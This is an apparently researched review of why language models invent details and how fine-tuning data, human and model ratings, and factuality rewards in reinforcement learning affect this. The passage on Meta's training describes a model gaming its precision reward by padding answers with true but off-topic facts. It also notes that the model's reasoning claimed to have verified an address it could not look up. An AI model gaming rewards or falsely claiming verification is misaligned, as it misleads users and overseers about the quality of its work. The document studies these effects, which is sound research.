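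The model learned the unknown facts slowly. It did best on the test questions after 5 to 10 passes through the training data, when it had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 passes it had learned both kinds and did worse. When half the examples were unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8% between those two points. When all were unknown, it fell from 37.5% to 25.8%. Even on questions that the original model had answered reliably, the model trained only on unknown facts ended up answering 55.8% correctly.

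A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K and U are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, each as a share of the training set. Learning the unknown half of a mixed set therefore lowers accuracy by about four percentage points. Accuracy also fell on kinds of question that were not in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues concluded that the model had probably learned to give answers that its stored knowledge didn't support.

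They then replaced the answers to the unknown examples with "I don't know". The model now answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Per 100 questions, that is about 36 right answers and 22 wrong ones, compared with 43 right and 57 wrong before. The model could therefore learn either to guess or to decline from the same unfamiliar questions, depending on the answers paired with them.

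Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, studied how a model answers when it has no stored answer. They trained Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions, and in one version every unfamiliar training question had B or C as its answer. The model learned what kind of answer goes with an unfamiliar question, and its predictions on new unfamiliar questions moved towards an even split between B and C.

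Kang and colleagues also trained the model on film and book plots. As the titles became less familiar, its answers stayed about as detailed, but more of the details were wrong. For example, it correctly described *The Whales of August* as a story about two elderly sisters in Maine but called Bette Davis's character Susanna instead of Libby.

### Guessing or forgetting

Some of the errors Gekhman and colleagues counted were on facts the model had known before, so it may have forgotten them instead of learning to guess. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, argue that forgetting is the main cause. They repeated the experiment with Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. In the version they report in most detail, accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set peaked at 93%, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned unknown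 facts. Accuracy didn't fall when the training set contained only known facts.

To separate the two explanations, they taught a model the countries of made-up places, some with realistic names, such as "Bergadena", and others with codes, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". All of these facts were new to the model, so if it were learning to guess, both kinds should do similar harm. But a million realistic names lowered accuracy on real places by 39 points, while a million codes lowered it by no more than 4. Kaplan and colleagues conclude that new facts interfere with stored facts about similar names. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece, for instance, makes the model more likely to put Milan there.

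This is good evidence about how a model loses facts, but weaker evidence about invented details, which mostly concern facts the model never had. Kaplan and colleagues counted an error only if the model had previously known the answer. Forgetting also can't easily explain why Kang and colleagues' model chose B and C. Fine-tuning on unknown facts probably makes a model both forget facts and invent details.

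### Long answers with the unknown claims removed

Most of these experiments used short answers. Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026), in *Stick to What You Know*, tested the idea on ordinary example answers from a public collection of conversations. They divided each answer into claims and asked Qwen3-4B five questions about each factual claim, sampling two replies per question. The model couldn't consistently recall about a fifth of the claims.

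They trained one copy of the model on the original answers and another on versions without those claims, then had both write biographies of 500 people. Factual precision was 36.0% for the first copy and 56.2% for the second. The first copy declined to write 4 of the biographies, and the second declined 252. Based on the published percentages, unsupported claims fell from about 9,000 to 2,000, and supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561.

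In a stricter test, Becker and colleagues varied only the mix of known and unknown claims in the example answers. Each training set had the same prompts, including 302 for which the example answer was a refusal.

| Share of factual claims the model knew | Factual precision | Supported claims | Biographies declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 2,679 | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 4,268 | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 3,680 | 4 |

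Precision was almost the same whether half or all of the claims were unknown. The 302 refusals also had much more effect on the model when none of its other examples contained unknown claims. Kang and colleagues' results suggest that this is because a model can't learn a consistent response to unfamiliar questions when some examples are refusals and others are detailed answers. However, the three sets also differed somewhat in the number of claims per answer, and the experiment used only one small model.

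At least one developer has acted on this research. Gekhman and colleagues report that Meta matched the fine-tuning examples for its Llama 3 models to what the models had learned in pretraining.

### When developers asked for specific replies

Human ratings could reward detail more directly, and some developers once asked raters to do so. Goren and colleagues note that the instructions for judging conversational systems, including Google's Meena and LaMDA, led raters to prefer specific replies. Human and AI judges received similar guidance in some tests of factual question answering. Google also trained LaMDA using ratings for specificity, safety, sensibleness and interest.

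A specific reply fits what the other person said, unlike "That's nice", which could follow almost anything. Raters can reward specificity without rewarding an invented birthday. These instructions show that specificity was a goal, but they don't show that raters preferred false details.

Later instructions put more weight on accuracy. The instructions for *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), a collection of ratings for training reward models, told raters to search the internet when unsure and to rate correct answers above incorrect ones. If a question had no definite answer, raters were supposed to prefer the reply that expressed uncertainty. But the instructions also treated incomplete answers as less correct than complete ones. A rater who followed them without looking up Ellingsen's birthday might mark down "in 1884" for leaving out the day.

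### Errors that raters miss

Raters who are told to check facts can still miss errors. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo asked crowdworkers to check news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides for factual errors using Wikipedia or Google. Some of the models that wrote these texts had hidden instructions to sound cautious or authoritative. The researchers then checked a sample themselves.

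| Hidden instruction | Answers in which crowdworkers reported a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The authoritative answers had the most errors, but the crowdworkers reported the fewest in them. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they had fewer claims that could be wrong. A separate group generally gave more assertive answers higher ratings for overall quality. In an earlier part of the study, refusing a request lowered the quality rating most, while a factual error lowered it much less.

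Raters may also read the end of an answer less carefully. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked raters' mouse movements and found that they tended to skip the later part of answers, especially answers they rejected. In the 2023 biographies that Min and colleagues studied, precision was lowest towards the end, so raters may be missing the passages with the most invented details.

However, neither assertive wording nor a lack of hedging is the same as precise content. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) looked for expressions of certainty and uncertainty in several datasets of human preferences. Hedges such as "I'm not sure" appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones. Raters slightly preferred plain statements to both hedged and emphatically certain ones.

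Raters who dislike hedges have a reason to mark down "She was probably born on 3 May 1884" but not "She was born in 1884", which is as plain as a sentence with the full date.

Zhou and colleagues also tested how readers respond to such wording. They showed 25 people a question and only the opening of an AI's reply, such as "I'm certain it's", and asked whether they would rely on the answer. People relied on plain openings nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones, so a model that states an invented date plainly will sound sure of it. But the participants never saw the answers, so the experiment can't show whether people trust a full date more than a year.

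### How a reward model can favour dates that raters reject

A reward model usually learns which of two answers a rater preferred, but not why. Training adjusts its scores, r, so that the following formula predicts the raters' choices as well as possible:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The reward model can therefore learn to favor whatever the preferred answers have in common. Zhou and colleagues found that a public reward model trained on some of the same preference data scored hedged openings lowest. Plain openings averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86.

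A reward model could even learn to favour false dates that raters mark down. Suppose, for illustration, that raters compare full dates with correct years, and half of the full dates are false. The raters look up half of the full dates, choosing the full date if it is true and the year if it isn't. When they don't look a date up, they choose the full date 80% of the time.

| Full date | Chosen over the year |
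|---|---|
| True | 90% |
| False | 40% |
| All dates together | 65% |

These raters reject most false dates. But a reward model that can't distinguish true dates from false ones learns only the overall 65% preference for full dates, so it scores every full date higher than the year alone. The language model can then raise its reward by adding a full date, whether or not it has learned the correct one.

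Kang and colleagues found a similar problem in practice. They trained a reward model on biographies and plots written by GPT-3.5, using FActScore's verdicts as labels. The model greatly overestimated the accuracy of answers about unfamiliar subjects. Its training data included accurate claims that it could not verify, and it had apparently learned to lean towards rating unfamiliar claims as accurate. The labels came from fact-checking software, so more careful raters would not necessarily have solved the problem.

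Reward models can detect errors about familiar facts. In *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), a reward model scored replies to a question about the capital of Italy. "Rome" scored highest, and adding a wrong detail, as in "Rome, GA", lowered the score. Even a correct addition, "also known as The Eternal City", lowered it at first, and the score only partly recovered. This is a single example about a famous city, and a reward model is much less likely to detect a wrong birthday for an obscure botanist.

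### Detail, length and vagueness

Hosking and colleagues found that raters preferred longer answers until repetition became a problem. Longer answers usually contain more details, so it is hard to tell whether raters like the length or the detail. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined cases in which raters disagreed and found that they often wanted different amounts of detail.

Raters' written reasons don't settle the question. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a later collection, 42% to 68% of the explanations contained a word linked to correctness, depending on the group of data, and 22% to 47% contained one linked to length or detail. But the correctness words included "complete", "informative" and "missing", which a rater could also use to praise a full date or complain about its absence. "Vague" was on a separate list of criticisms, under coherence.

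Some reward models are biased towards vague answers, which is evidence against a general preference for precision. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models trained on the same preference data and found that they favoured vague answers more often than people did. In one example, the reward model preferred an answer that made many broad claims. It may have been rewarding the number of claims, in which case adding "born in 1884" would earn a model as much reward as adding a full date.

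### A false date against a true year

The most direct test would show raters two answers that differ only in one detail, such as one with a false full date and one with just the correct year. It would compare the choices of raters who checked the facts with those of raters who didn't, then repeat the comparison with reward models. No one seems to have published such an experiment with human raters. *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence* (2026) compares answers at different levels of precision, but uses a fixed rule to decide which answer is preferable. The rule ranks a wrong answer below even "I don't know". A careful reader might do the same, but this doesn't show what raters do.

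Preference training can also reduce errors. Becker and colleagues used the same 500 biographies to test OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers published copies from successive stages of post-training.

| Stage completed | Factual precision | Biographies declined |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers | 30.7% | 9 |
| Preference training | 45.7% | 200 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 51.8% | 229 |

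Much of the improvement came from the model declining to answer. The biographies it did write grew from about 31 checkable claims to 38 after preference training, based on the published totals. On a broader set of 500 subjects, where it seldom declined, precision barely changed (77.9%, then 76.6%, then 78.5%). Preference training seems to have taught this model to decline more often and to say more when it answers. The preferences used at this stage don't have to come from people, so the result is only indirect evidence about human ratings.

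Yona and colleagues argue that progress on short factual questions has come mostly from models storing more facts, and much less from their getting better at detecting which facts they lack. They add that developers are often unwilling to give up correct answers in exchange for fewer errors. If so, falling error rates don't show that ratings have stopped rewarding guesses.

The evidence that example answers teach models to invent details is fairly strong, because when researchers changed the examples, the models' errors changed too. The evidence that ratings do so is weaker. Raters miss many errors, and reward models can overrate claims they can't check, so an invented date may well not lower an answer's score. Researchers don't yet know whether an invented date scores higher than the correct year alone, and some reward models' bias towards vague answers suggests that it sometimes scores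 lower.

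## Reinforcement learning with a reward for factual accuracy

Human raters miss many false claims, and so do reward models trained on their ratings. Software that checks claims one at a time catches more, so a developer can use its results as the reward instead. Huang and Chen tried an early form of this in 2024. They checked answers by Gemma-2B, a small Google model, against Wikipedia, and trained the model to favour the answers and individual sentences that passed. The model mainly learned to say more. Its answers grew from an average of 66.8 claims to 135.1, while factual precision rose only from 77.4% to 79.6%.

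Huang and Chen collected the answers before each round of training, so the data soon went out of date. In online reinforcement learning, the software scores answers that the current version of the model has just written. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta applied this method to long answers in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2026, first released in August 2025).

### The training loop

Meta's researchers started with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 8 billion parameters, and 7,000 questions written by a larger model. They used 3,000 of the questions to teach Llama to reason in writing before it answers. It wrote ten answers to each, and they trained it to imitate the one with the highest precision. The other 4,000 questions were for reinforcement learning, which repeats four steps:

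1. The model writes four answers to a question, each with its reasoning first.
2. VeriScore, the claim-checking method described earlier, checks the claims in each final answer.
3. A program computes a reward for each answer and subtracts the average of the four.
4. Training makes the text of above-average answers more likely and the text of below-average answers less likely.

VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for reinforcement learning. The researchers ran its steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds.

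The reward applies to the whole answer. If a high-scoring answer includes an invented date, training makes the date more likely along with the rest of the answer. The model learns to leave such dates out only because, over many questions, answers without them tend to score higher.

### Precision, detail and relevance

The reward has three terms:

R = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × B

F is the number of claims that VeriScore finds supported, and T is the total number of claims. B is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much the second and third terms count. An answer in the wrong format gets −1.

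The first term is factual precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, which also lowers the reward for very short answers. One correct claim out of one scores 0.5, while 30 out of 30 scores 0.97. The second term rewards detail, measured by the number of supported claims, and its logarithm makes each further claim worth less than the last. The third term is meant to keep the answer relevant. The judge is the original Llama model, which writes its own answer and then picks the better of the two.

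The detail term only slightly increases the incentive to add doubtful claims. If an answer has 40 claims, 30 of them correct, and λ is zero, another claim raises the expected reward only if it has a better than 73% chance of being right. With λ at 0.1, the highest weight the researchers report, that threshold falls to about 65% (using natural logarithms). F1@64 would favour adding a claim with a 30% chance. The detail term therefore does little to encourage guessing, though it strongly encourages adding claims that are easy to get right.

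### What the model learned from each reward

The researchers trained the model with different combinations of reward terms and tested it on six sets of questions. GPT-4o compared the trained model's answers with the original model's, so a win rate of 50% means the two were equally good.

| Terms in the reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
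| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail (λ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (λ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (λ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone raised it by 24.7 points, but GPT-4o rated the original model's answers better more often than not. The model had started to game the reward, raising its score in ways the developers didn't intend. In an early experiment, the researchers asked who Leon Wildes was. The model replied that he was an immigration attorney, said that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Adding the detail term made this worse, because the model raised both precision and the number of supported claims by including more general statements that were true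 but had little to do with the question.

The relevance term largely fixed the problem. When the reward covered precision and relevance, precision was 23.1 points above the original model's, the number of supported claims was 23% higher, and the win rate was 54.4%. The researchers report this version as their main result, although it gave no direct reward for the extra detail. When they gave detail a heavy weight, the model made 88% more supported claims than the original, but the win rate dropped to 45.7%.

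For comparison, they also trained the model offline on pairs of its own answers, teaching it to prefer the more accurate answer in each pair. Precision reached 67.8%, but the win rate was only 37.8%. This doesn't settle whether online training is better, because they chose the pairs without considering relevance.

A relevance term may not always be enough. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026), which retested several methods, examined a reward with the same kinds of terms. The relevance term contributed little to the total, and the reward rose with the number of true but off-topic claims in a biography. For each method that produced long answers, about two fifths of those answers contained such claims.

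Other developers have tried to remove the incentive to pad. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim. For example, if a correct claim earns 1 point and the penalty is 0.3, adding a claim raises the expected reward only when it is more than 30% likely to be right. *Baichuan-M3* (2026), which covers a medical model from the Chinese company Baichuan, describes grouping claims that mean the same thing, so that repetition doesn't count, and giving more weight to claims central to the answer.

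### Whether detail costs accuracy

In Meta's experiment, the model made both more correct claims and fewer false ones, although people often assume that a model has to become vaguer or briefer to become more accurate. This was possible because the original model was stating things it had no basis for and leaving out things it could have got right.

When relevance was also rewarded, raising the detail weight from zero to 0.1 increased the number of supported claims by half and lowered precision by only about one point. The main loss was in relevance. But the longer answers also contained an average of 17.0 unsupported claims, up from 10.8, which matters to anyone who needs the whole answer to be right.

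These results concern the number of claims, not their precision. Meta's researchers include two answers about Bellevue Hospital in New York that show the difference. The original model wrote that John Watts founded the hospital on 26 April 1738 and that its emergency department had over 170,000 visits a year. It also listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model gave the correct founding year, 1736, named no founder, and said only that the emergency department was "one of the busiest in New York City".

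The trained model's answer also gave the hospital's address twice and added that Bellevue "played a critical role" in the response to Covid-19. In its reasoning, the model wrote that it had verified the address before, although it could not look anything up. Training removed many of the invented details, partly by replacing them with safer, more general statements.

### One invented date under two rewards

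A proportional reward, such as Meta's precision term, subtracts a little for each wrong claim. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) proposed a binary reward, which is 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the answer and the retrieved web pages, and 0 if it finds any.

Suppose a model writes four answers about Marta Ellingsen, the imaginary botanist, and invents a birthday that contradicts the sources. The table gives each answer's reward and, in brackets, how far that reward is above or below the average of the four.

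| Answer | Correct claims | Proportional reward | Binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine correct claims and an invented birthday | 9 of 10 | 0.82 (+0.04) | 0 (−0.75) |
| The same nine and the correct year of birth | 10 of 10 | 0.91 (+0.13) | 1 (+0.25) |
| The same nine and nothing about her birth | 9 of 9 | 0.90 (+0.12) | 1 (+0.25) |
| "Marta Ellingsen was a botanist." | 1 of 1 | 0.50 (−0.28) | 1 (+0.25) |

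Under the proportional reward, the answer with the invented birthday scores slightly above average because one of the others is so short. Training would therefore make the false date a little more likely. The binary reward strongly discourages the false date, but it gives the single sentence about a botanist the same score as the full biography.

To prevent such short answers, Tong Chen and colleagues also penalize the model during training for diverging from the original model. When they made this penalty too weak, the model wrote brief, uninformative answers. With a stronger penalty, the easiest way to earn the reward is to keep most of the original answer and drop the doubtful parts.

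After this training, Qwen3-8B's biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6. The number of correct claims barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6, while incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5. The model improved by saying less, and almost all of what it left out was false. On short questions about lesser-known subjects, wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%, while right answers fell only from about 20% to 18%. The model answered "I don't know" to most of the other questions.

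The paper also reports training the same model with VeriScore as a proportional reward. The share of incorrect claims in biographies fell from 76.2% to 51.7%, compared with 45.8% for the binary reward. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, the proportional reward cut the model's score from 54.7 to 42.2, while the binary reward left it at 53.9. With the proportional reward, the model had learned to add irrelevant facts and make broad statements that were trivially true. The paper's description of this VeriScore reward includes no relevance term, so the reward is probably closer to Meta's precision-only version than to its main one.

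The binary reward penalises only contradictions, so it can miss invented details about obscure subjects, where they are most common. If no web page gives Ellingsen's birthday, nothing contradicts "3 May 1884", and the answer earns the full point. VeriScore would reject the date, but it would also reject a true birthday that no page mentions.

### A reward based on what the model can already say

In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) at the Chinese company Baidu tried to reward a model for stating what it has already learned and nothing else. Before training with their method, KLCF, they had the original model answer each question eight times, then checked its claims against Wikipedia. The supported claims became a checklist for that question. They used both the supported and refuted claims to train a small model that estimates whether a claim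 is true without looking it up.

The main reward has three parts: the share of checklist facts that an answer mentions, the share of those that it gets right, and the average truth estimate for all its claims. Because training requires no lookups, scoring an answer takes about 2 seconds, compared with 11 for FActScore.

If the original model never gave Ellingsen's correct birthday, the checklist has no birthday on it, so only the truth estimate penalises an invented one. Suppose an answer covers the whole checklist correctly, and the small model rates nine of its claims at 0.9 and the invented birthday at 0.3. With the weights the researchers chose (a quarter, a quarter and a half), the answer scores 0.92, compared with 0.95 without the birthday. This reward is also proportional, so a single invented detail lowers it only slightly.

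The table gives results for Qwen2.5-14B. Precision and recall are for questions based on Wikipedia articles, with a target of 32 correct claims. The win rate is against the original model on LongFact's questions.

| Reward | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 43.5% | 66.1% | |
| Checklist only | 42.4% | 67.8% | 95.0% |
| Checklist and truth estimate | 55.2% | 68.1% | 94.6% |
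| Truth estimate only | 72.4% | 36.9% | 36.8% |

Rewarding only truth raised precision the most but cut recall by nearly half. Combining the rewards raised precision by 12 points with no loss of recall. The win rates are high partly because the original model had only been pretrained and was easy to beat. A judge's preference is also a poor guide to accuracy, since the checklist-only model won 95% of comparisons even though its precision was slightly lower than the original's on both sets of questions.

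Li and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't teach a model new facts and that it may reinforce the original model's mistakes when the Wikipedia check misses them.

### Rewards for covering the right points

Developers also train models with rubrics, which list the points a good answer to a particular question should include. A grader, usually another model, marks which points the answer covers, and the reward is the weighted share of points covered. Unlike counting claims, this measures how much of the information someone wants is in the answer. But a rubric for Ellingsen's biography might include "gives her date of birth", and a grader that looks only for coverage could award the point for any date, which would encourage the model to invent one if it didn't know the real date.

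In *Eat Your Precision* (October 2026), Ryu, Kim and colleagues measured how a reward for factual accuracy affects Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers to medical questions. They divided each answer into units of about a sentence and defined precision as the share of units that are both factually correct and needed to cover the rubric, so a true but superfluous sentence lowers precision. GPT-5.4 graded the results.

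| Reward | Rubric coverage | Precision | Win rate over original | Length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 22.6% | 46.6% | | 2,432 |
| Coverage only | 35.7% | 25.5% | 3.1% | 9,195 |
| Coverage, with correctness and necessity added to the rubric | 37.6% | 27.6% | 4.3% | 8,457 |
| Coverage and precision combined | 32.5% | 53.2% | 68.0% | 3,533 |

Trained on coverage alone, the model covered more of the wanted points, but its answers became almost four times as long, and the grader preferred them to the original's in only 3.1% of cases. Simply adding "be factually correct" and "be necessary" to the rubric barely helped, perhaps because they were only two points among many. Ryu and colleagues instead had the grader judge every unit, and combined precision with coverage in the same way that F1@K combines precision with recall. This kept most of the extra coverage and raised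 the win rate to 68.0%. On OpenAI's HealthBench, the win rate rose from 7.1% to 74.1%. (The paper's abstract gives smaller gains because it compares the method with a stronger alternative, which adds new points to the rubric during training.)

Much of the improvement came from cutting needless text. On a seven-point scale, the model trained with the new reward beat those trained with coverage rewards by 2.64 points for conciseness but by only 0.76 for factual correctness, where it scored about the same as the original model. Adding precision to the reward therefore seems to have prevented the loss of accuracy that coverage rewards cause, without making the model more accurate than it was before training.

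*From Refuse to Richness* (2026) starts with a reward for claims that the evidence supports. It adds a rubric for each question, because checking the claims a model makes can't show what the model left out.

### When the checker is wrong

A model trained on a checker's verdicts also learns the checker's mistakes. If the checker rejects true claims about obscure people because it can't find evidence for them, the model learns to avoid those claims. If it accepts a common misconception, training doesn't discourage the model from repeating it. Meta's researchers used different models to run VeriScore in training and in testing, which reduces the risk that Llama had only learned one checker's quirks. But both versions extract claims and search for evidence in the same way, and no people checked the results.

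An independent test found much smaller gains. Luo and colleagues trained five open-weight models separately with Meta's type of reward and with the binary one, then tested them with VeriScore, run by GPT-5. For Llama-3.1-8B, precision was 62.9% before training, 63.0% with the first reward and 62.6% with the second. Recall rose from 67.7% to about 81% with either. Because precision barely changed, the model was making more incorrect claims as well as more correct ones.

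The two studies used different training questions and prepared the models differently, so this doesn't show that Meta's result was wrong. But the results also depend heavily on how precision is measured. On the same set of difficult questions, Llama's precision before reinforcement learning was 22.2% in Meta's test and 58.9% in Luo and colleagues' test.

An AI judge that rates overall quality is an even worse guide to accuracy. When Tong Chen and colleagues corrected a factual error in an answer, the judge's score rose by only 0.1 out of ten. When they used this judge's scores as the reward for training Qwen3-8B, the share of incorrect claims in the model's biographies rose from 76.2% to 80.4%. This is some of the more direct evidence that rewarding apparent quality can increase invention, although it comes from an AI judge, not human raters.

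Most of these experiments used open-weight models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. Small models store fewer facts and make more errors, so dropping doubtful claims can improve their accuracy more. The same rewards might improve accuracy less in a leading model that already gets most claims right.

### Whether training for reasoning adds invented details

Most reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards correct answers to problems in mathematics and programming. Meta's researchers suspected that this makes models less factual elsewhere, and compared two reasoning models with similar models from the same developers. DeepSeek-R1 had a precision of 44.7%, against 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3, and QwQ-32B had 38.3%, against 51.4% for Qwen2.5-32B. QwQ-32B made more correct claims than its counterpart, while DeepSeek-R1 made fewer.

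*Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026) points out that such comparisons can't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the training data and rewards change at the same time. The review describes a comparison of 12 pairs of models on two sets of short factual questions. All four reasoning models that had learned from example answers before reinforcement learning did better than their counterparts. The three trained with reinforcement learning alone did worse on one of the sets.

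*Thinking to Recall* (2026) ran a cleaner test by switching reasoning on and off in the same model. It found that reasoning helped models recall facts, mainly because writing down related facts made the right answer easier to retrieve. But when the reasoning contained invented facts, the final answer was more likely to be wrong. In *PhantomBench* (2026), reasoning models invented more than other models, but allowing a model to reason for longer didn't make it invent more.

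There is less evidence on leading models. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested two of them on questions about a small simulated world where the correct answers are known exactly. GPT-5.5's error rate was 4.8% both with reasoning off and at the high setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6's was 7.2% without reasoning and 8.1% at the maximum setting. These questions don't test facts recalled from memory, so the results are weak evidence about invented details such as birthdays. OpenAI's biography tests are more relevant, and gpt-5-thinking made far fewer errors on them than o3. Both models reason before they answer, so something else in their training or design must account for most of the difference.

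This training may cause harm because the reward covers the reasoning as well as the answer. A model may make a false statement while reasoning, correct itself and answer correctly. Training then reinforces the whole text, including the false statement. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru (2026) found that models' recall of false statements reinforced in this way rose by 4.83% on average, compared with 0.17% for false statements that received no training signal. Models even memorised false statements that they had immediately retracted.

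Luo and colleagues tried to keep errors in the reasoning out of the answer. They trained models on examples in which each reasoning step is labeled, for example as "reliable" or "unreliable", and the final answer uses only the reliable steps. This training raised Llama-3.1-8B's precision from 62.9% to 70.4% and its recall from 67.7% to 79.0%. The gain in precision was larger than with either reinforcement learning reward in the same tests.

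## Teaching models to give a less precise answer

Meta's reward for accuracy had the side effect of leading its model to replace some invented details with more general statements. Other researchers have aimed for this directly, so that when a model can reliably give the year but not the day, it gives only the year.

### Several right answers to one question

Mark Bils, a professor at the University of Rochester, was born on 1 December 1958. In December 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT when he was born, and its answers included 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. All three had the right year but the wrong day and month. Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, argue that most tests underestimate what models know because they compare an answer with a single correct one, usually the most precise.

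The GRANOLA test (from "granularity of labels") has 12,452 questions, each with a list of correct answers from fine to coarse. For the birthplace of Fiona Lewis, the correct answers are Westcliff-on-Sea, Essex and England. The researchers took the questions from an existing collection, looked up descriptions of the people and places in Wikidata, and had Google's PaLM 2 write the coarser answers. A match at any level counts as accurate, but a separate score for informativeness falls with each coarser level.

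Decoding with Response Aggregation (DRAG) is a proposed method for getting coarser answers from a model. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness, and a further prompt is used to find what the answers have in common. For example, the three dates for Bils all fall in 1958, so the final answer is "1958". If the answers share nothing meaningful, the final answer is "I don't know".

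When PaLM 2 answered normally, accepting less precise answers raised its accuracy by only about 5 points, because it nearly always gave full detail, and a full date with the wrong day still counted as wrong. When several of its answers were merged into a less precise one, the gain was nearly 20 points. In the medium-sized version of PaLM 2, merging cut wrong answers from 50% to about 36%. Prompts that allowed "I don't know" cut errors about as much, but the model declined up to 20% of the questions, compared with 7% with merging. Merging helped most with obscure subjects. As subjects became less famous, accuracy on the precise answer fell steeply, while accuracy counting answers at any level of detail flattened out.

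Some of the gain may come from guessing. Yona and colleagues point out that a model can guess from a Russian-sounding name that someone was born in Russia. A few of the accepted answers are also almost uninformative, such as "a music label" for the question of which label represents a singer. But a name gives no clue to a birth year like 1958, so guessing can't explain cases like Bils's.

### Selective abstraction, step by step

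Merging is awkward for long answers, because two biographies of the same person may mention different facts. Goren and colleagues therefore edit a single answer, one claim at a time. Their method, selective abstraction, first appeared in February 2026 and has four stages:

1. The model writes its answer.
2. The model splits the answer into claims.
3. The model rates its confidence in each claim from 0 to 100. If a claim falls below a chosen threshold, the model writes a series of coarser versions, each implied by the one before, and rates those as well. The most precise version above the threshold replaces the claim. If no version passes, the claim disappears.
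4. The model writes the surviving statements up as a new text, without adding anything.

One of their examples is the sentence "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born on July 24, 1897". A model might be 99% confident that she was an aviator, 98% confident that she was American, and less confident about her birth date.

| Version of the claim | Illustrative confidence |
|---|---|
| Born on 24 July 1897 | 55% |
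| Born in July 1897 | 70% |
| Born in 1897 | 90% |
| Born in the 1890s | 96% |
| Born in the nineteenth century | 99% |

With a threshold of 85%, the sentence becomes "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator born in 1897". With a threshold of 95%, "in 1897" becomes "in the 1890s". A method that deletes doubtful claims would leave only "Amelia Earhart was an American aviator" in both cases. Earhart was born on 24 July 1897, so making the answer less precise removes a correct day. If the model's 55% confidence is well calibrated, this will happen with about half of such dates.

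The method depends on the model writing less and less precise versions of a claim, each of which follows from the one before. Goren and colleagues checked 582 of these steps by hand and found 96% valid. Most of the invalid steps changed a different part of the claim instead of making it less precise.

### How much information remains

To guard against trivial claims, Goren and colleagues also measure how much information survives. They treat a claim as informative if it is true of few things. For a claim c about a person,

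I(c) = 1 − log(number of people the claim fits) / log(number of people)

Wikidata lists 12,352,844 people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. This gives "born in London" an information score of 0.39, "born in England" 0.28, and "is a person" 0. Changing "born in London" to "born in England" therefore keeps about 70% of the original claim's information, while deleting the claim keeps none. An edited answer's coverage is its total information divided by the original answer's.

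The measure also counts false claims as information, so if the model had invented the London birthplace, removing it would lower coverage just as much as removing a true one. The counts are also rough. When an AI agent researched 500 of them on the web, its estimates differed from the Wikidata ones by 0.135 on average, which is more than London and England differ on this measure. The measure is better suited to comparing methods over thousands of claims than to judging a single edit.

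### Fewer errors, and sometimes a less useful answer

Goren and colleagues tested five models on FActScore's 183 biographies and 76 LongFact prompts. Raising the threshold removes errors but also information, so each method has a curve of error rate against coverage. A smaller area under the curve means a better tradeoff.

Making claims less precise worked better than deleting them for every model on both sets of prompts. The largest improvement was in GPT-5.2's biographies, where the area was 35.61% smaller. The researchers also gave GPT-5.6 Sol 100 unlabeled pairs of edited and original answers and had it choose the more useful answer in each pair.

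| Model | Reduction in area, biographies | Reduction in area, LongFact | Edited answer more useful | Tie | Original more useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 35.6% | 10.7% | 3 | 5 | 12 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26.3% | 20.4% | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 16.8% | 14.0% | 15 | 4 | 1 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 14.2% | 11.3% | 12 | 3 | 5 |
| Qwen3-4B Thinking | 10.5% | 9.9% | 10 | 7 | 3 |

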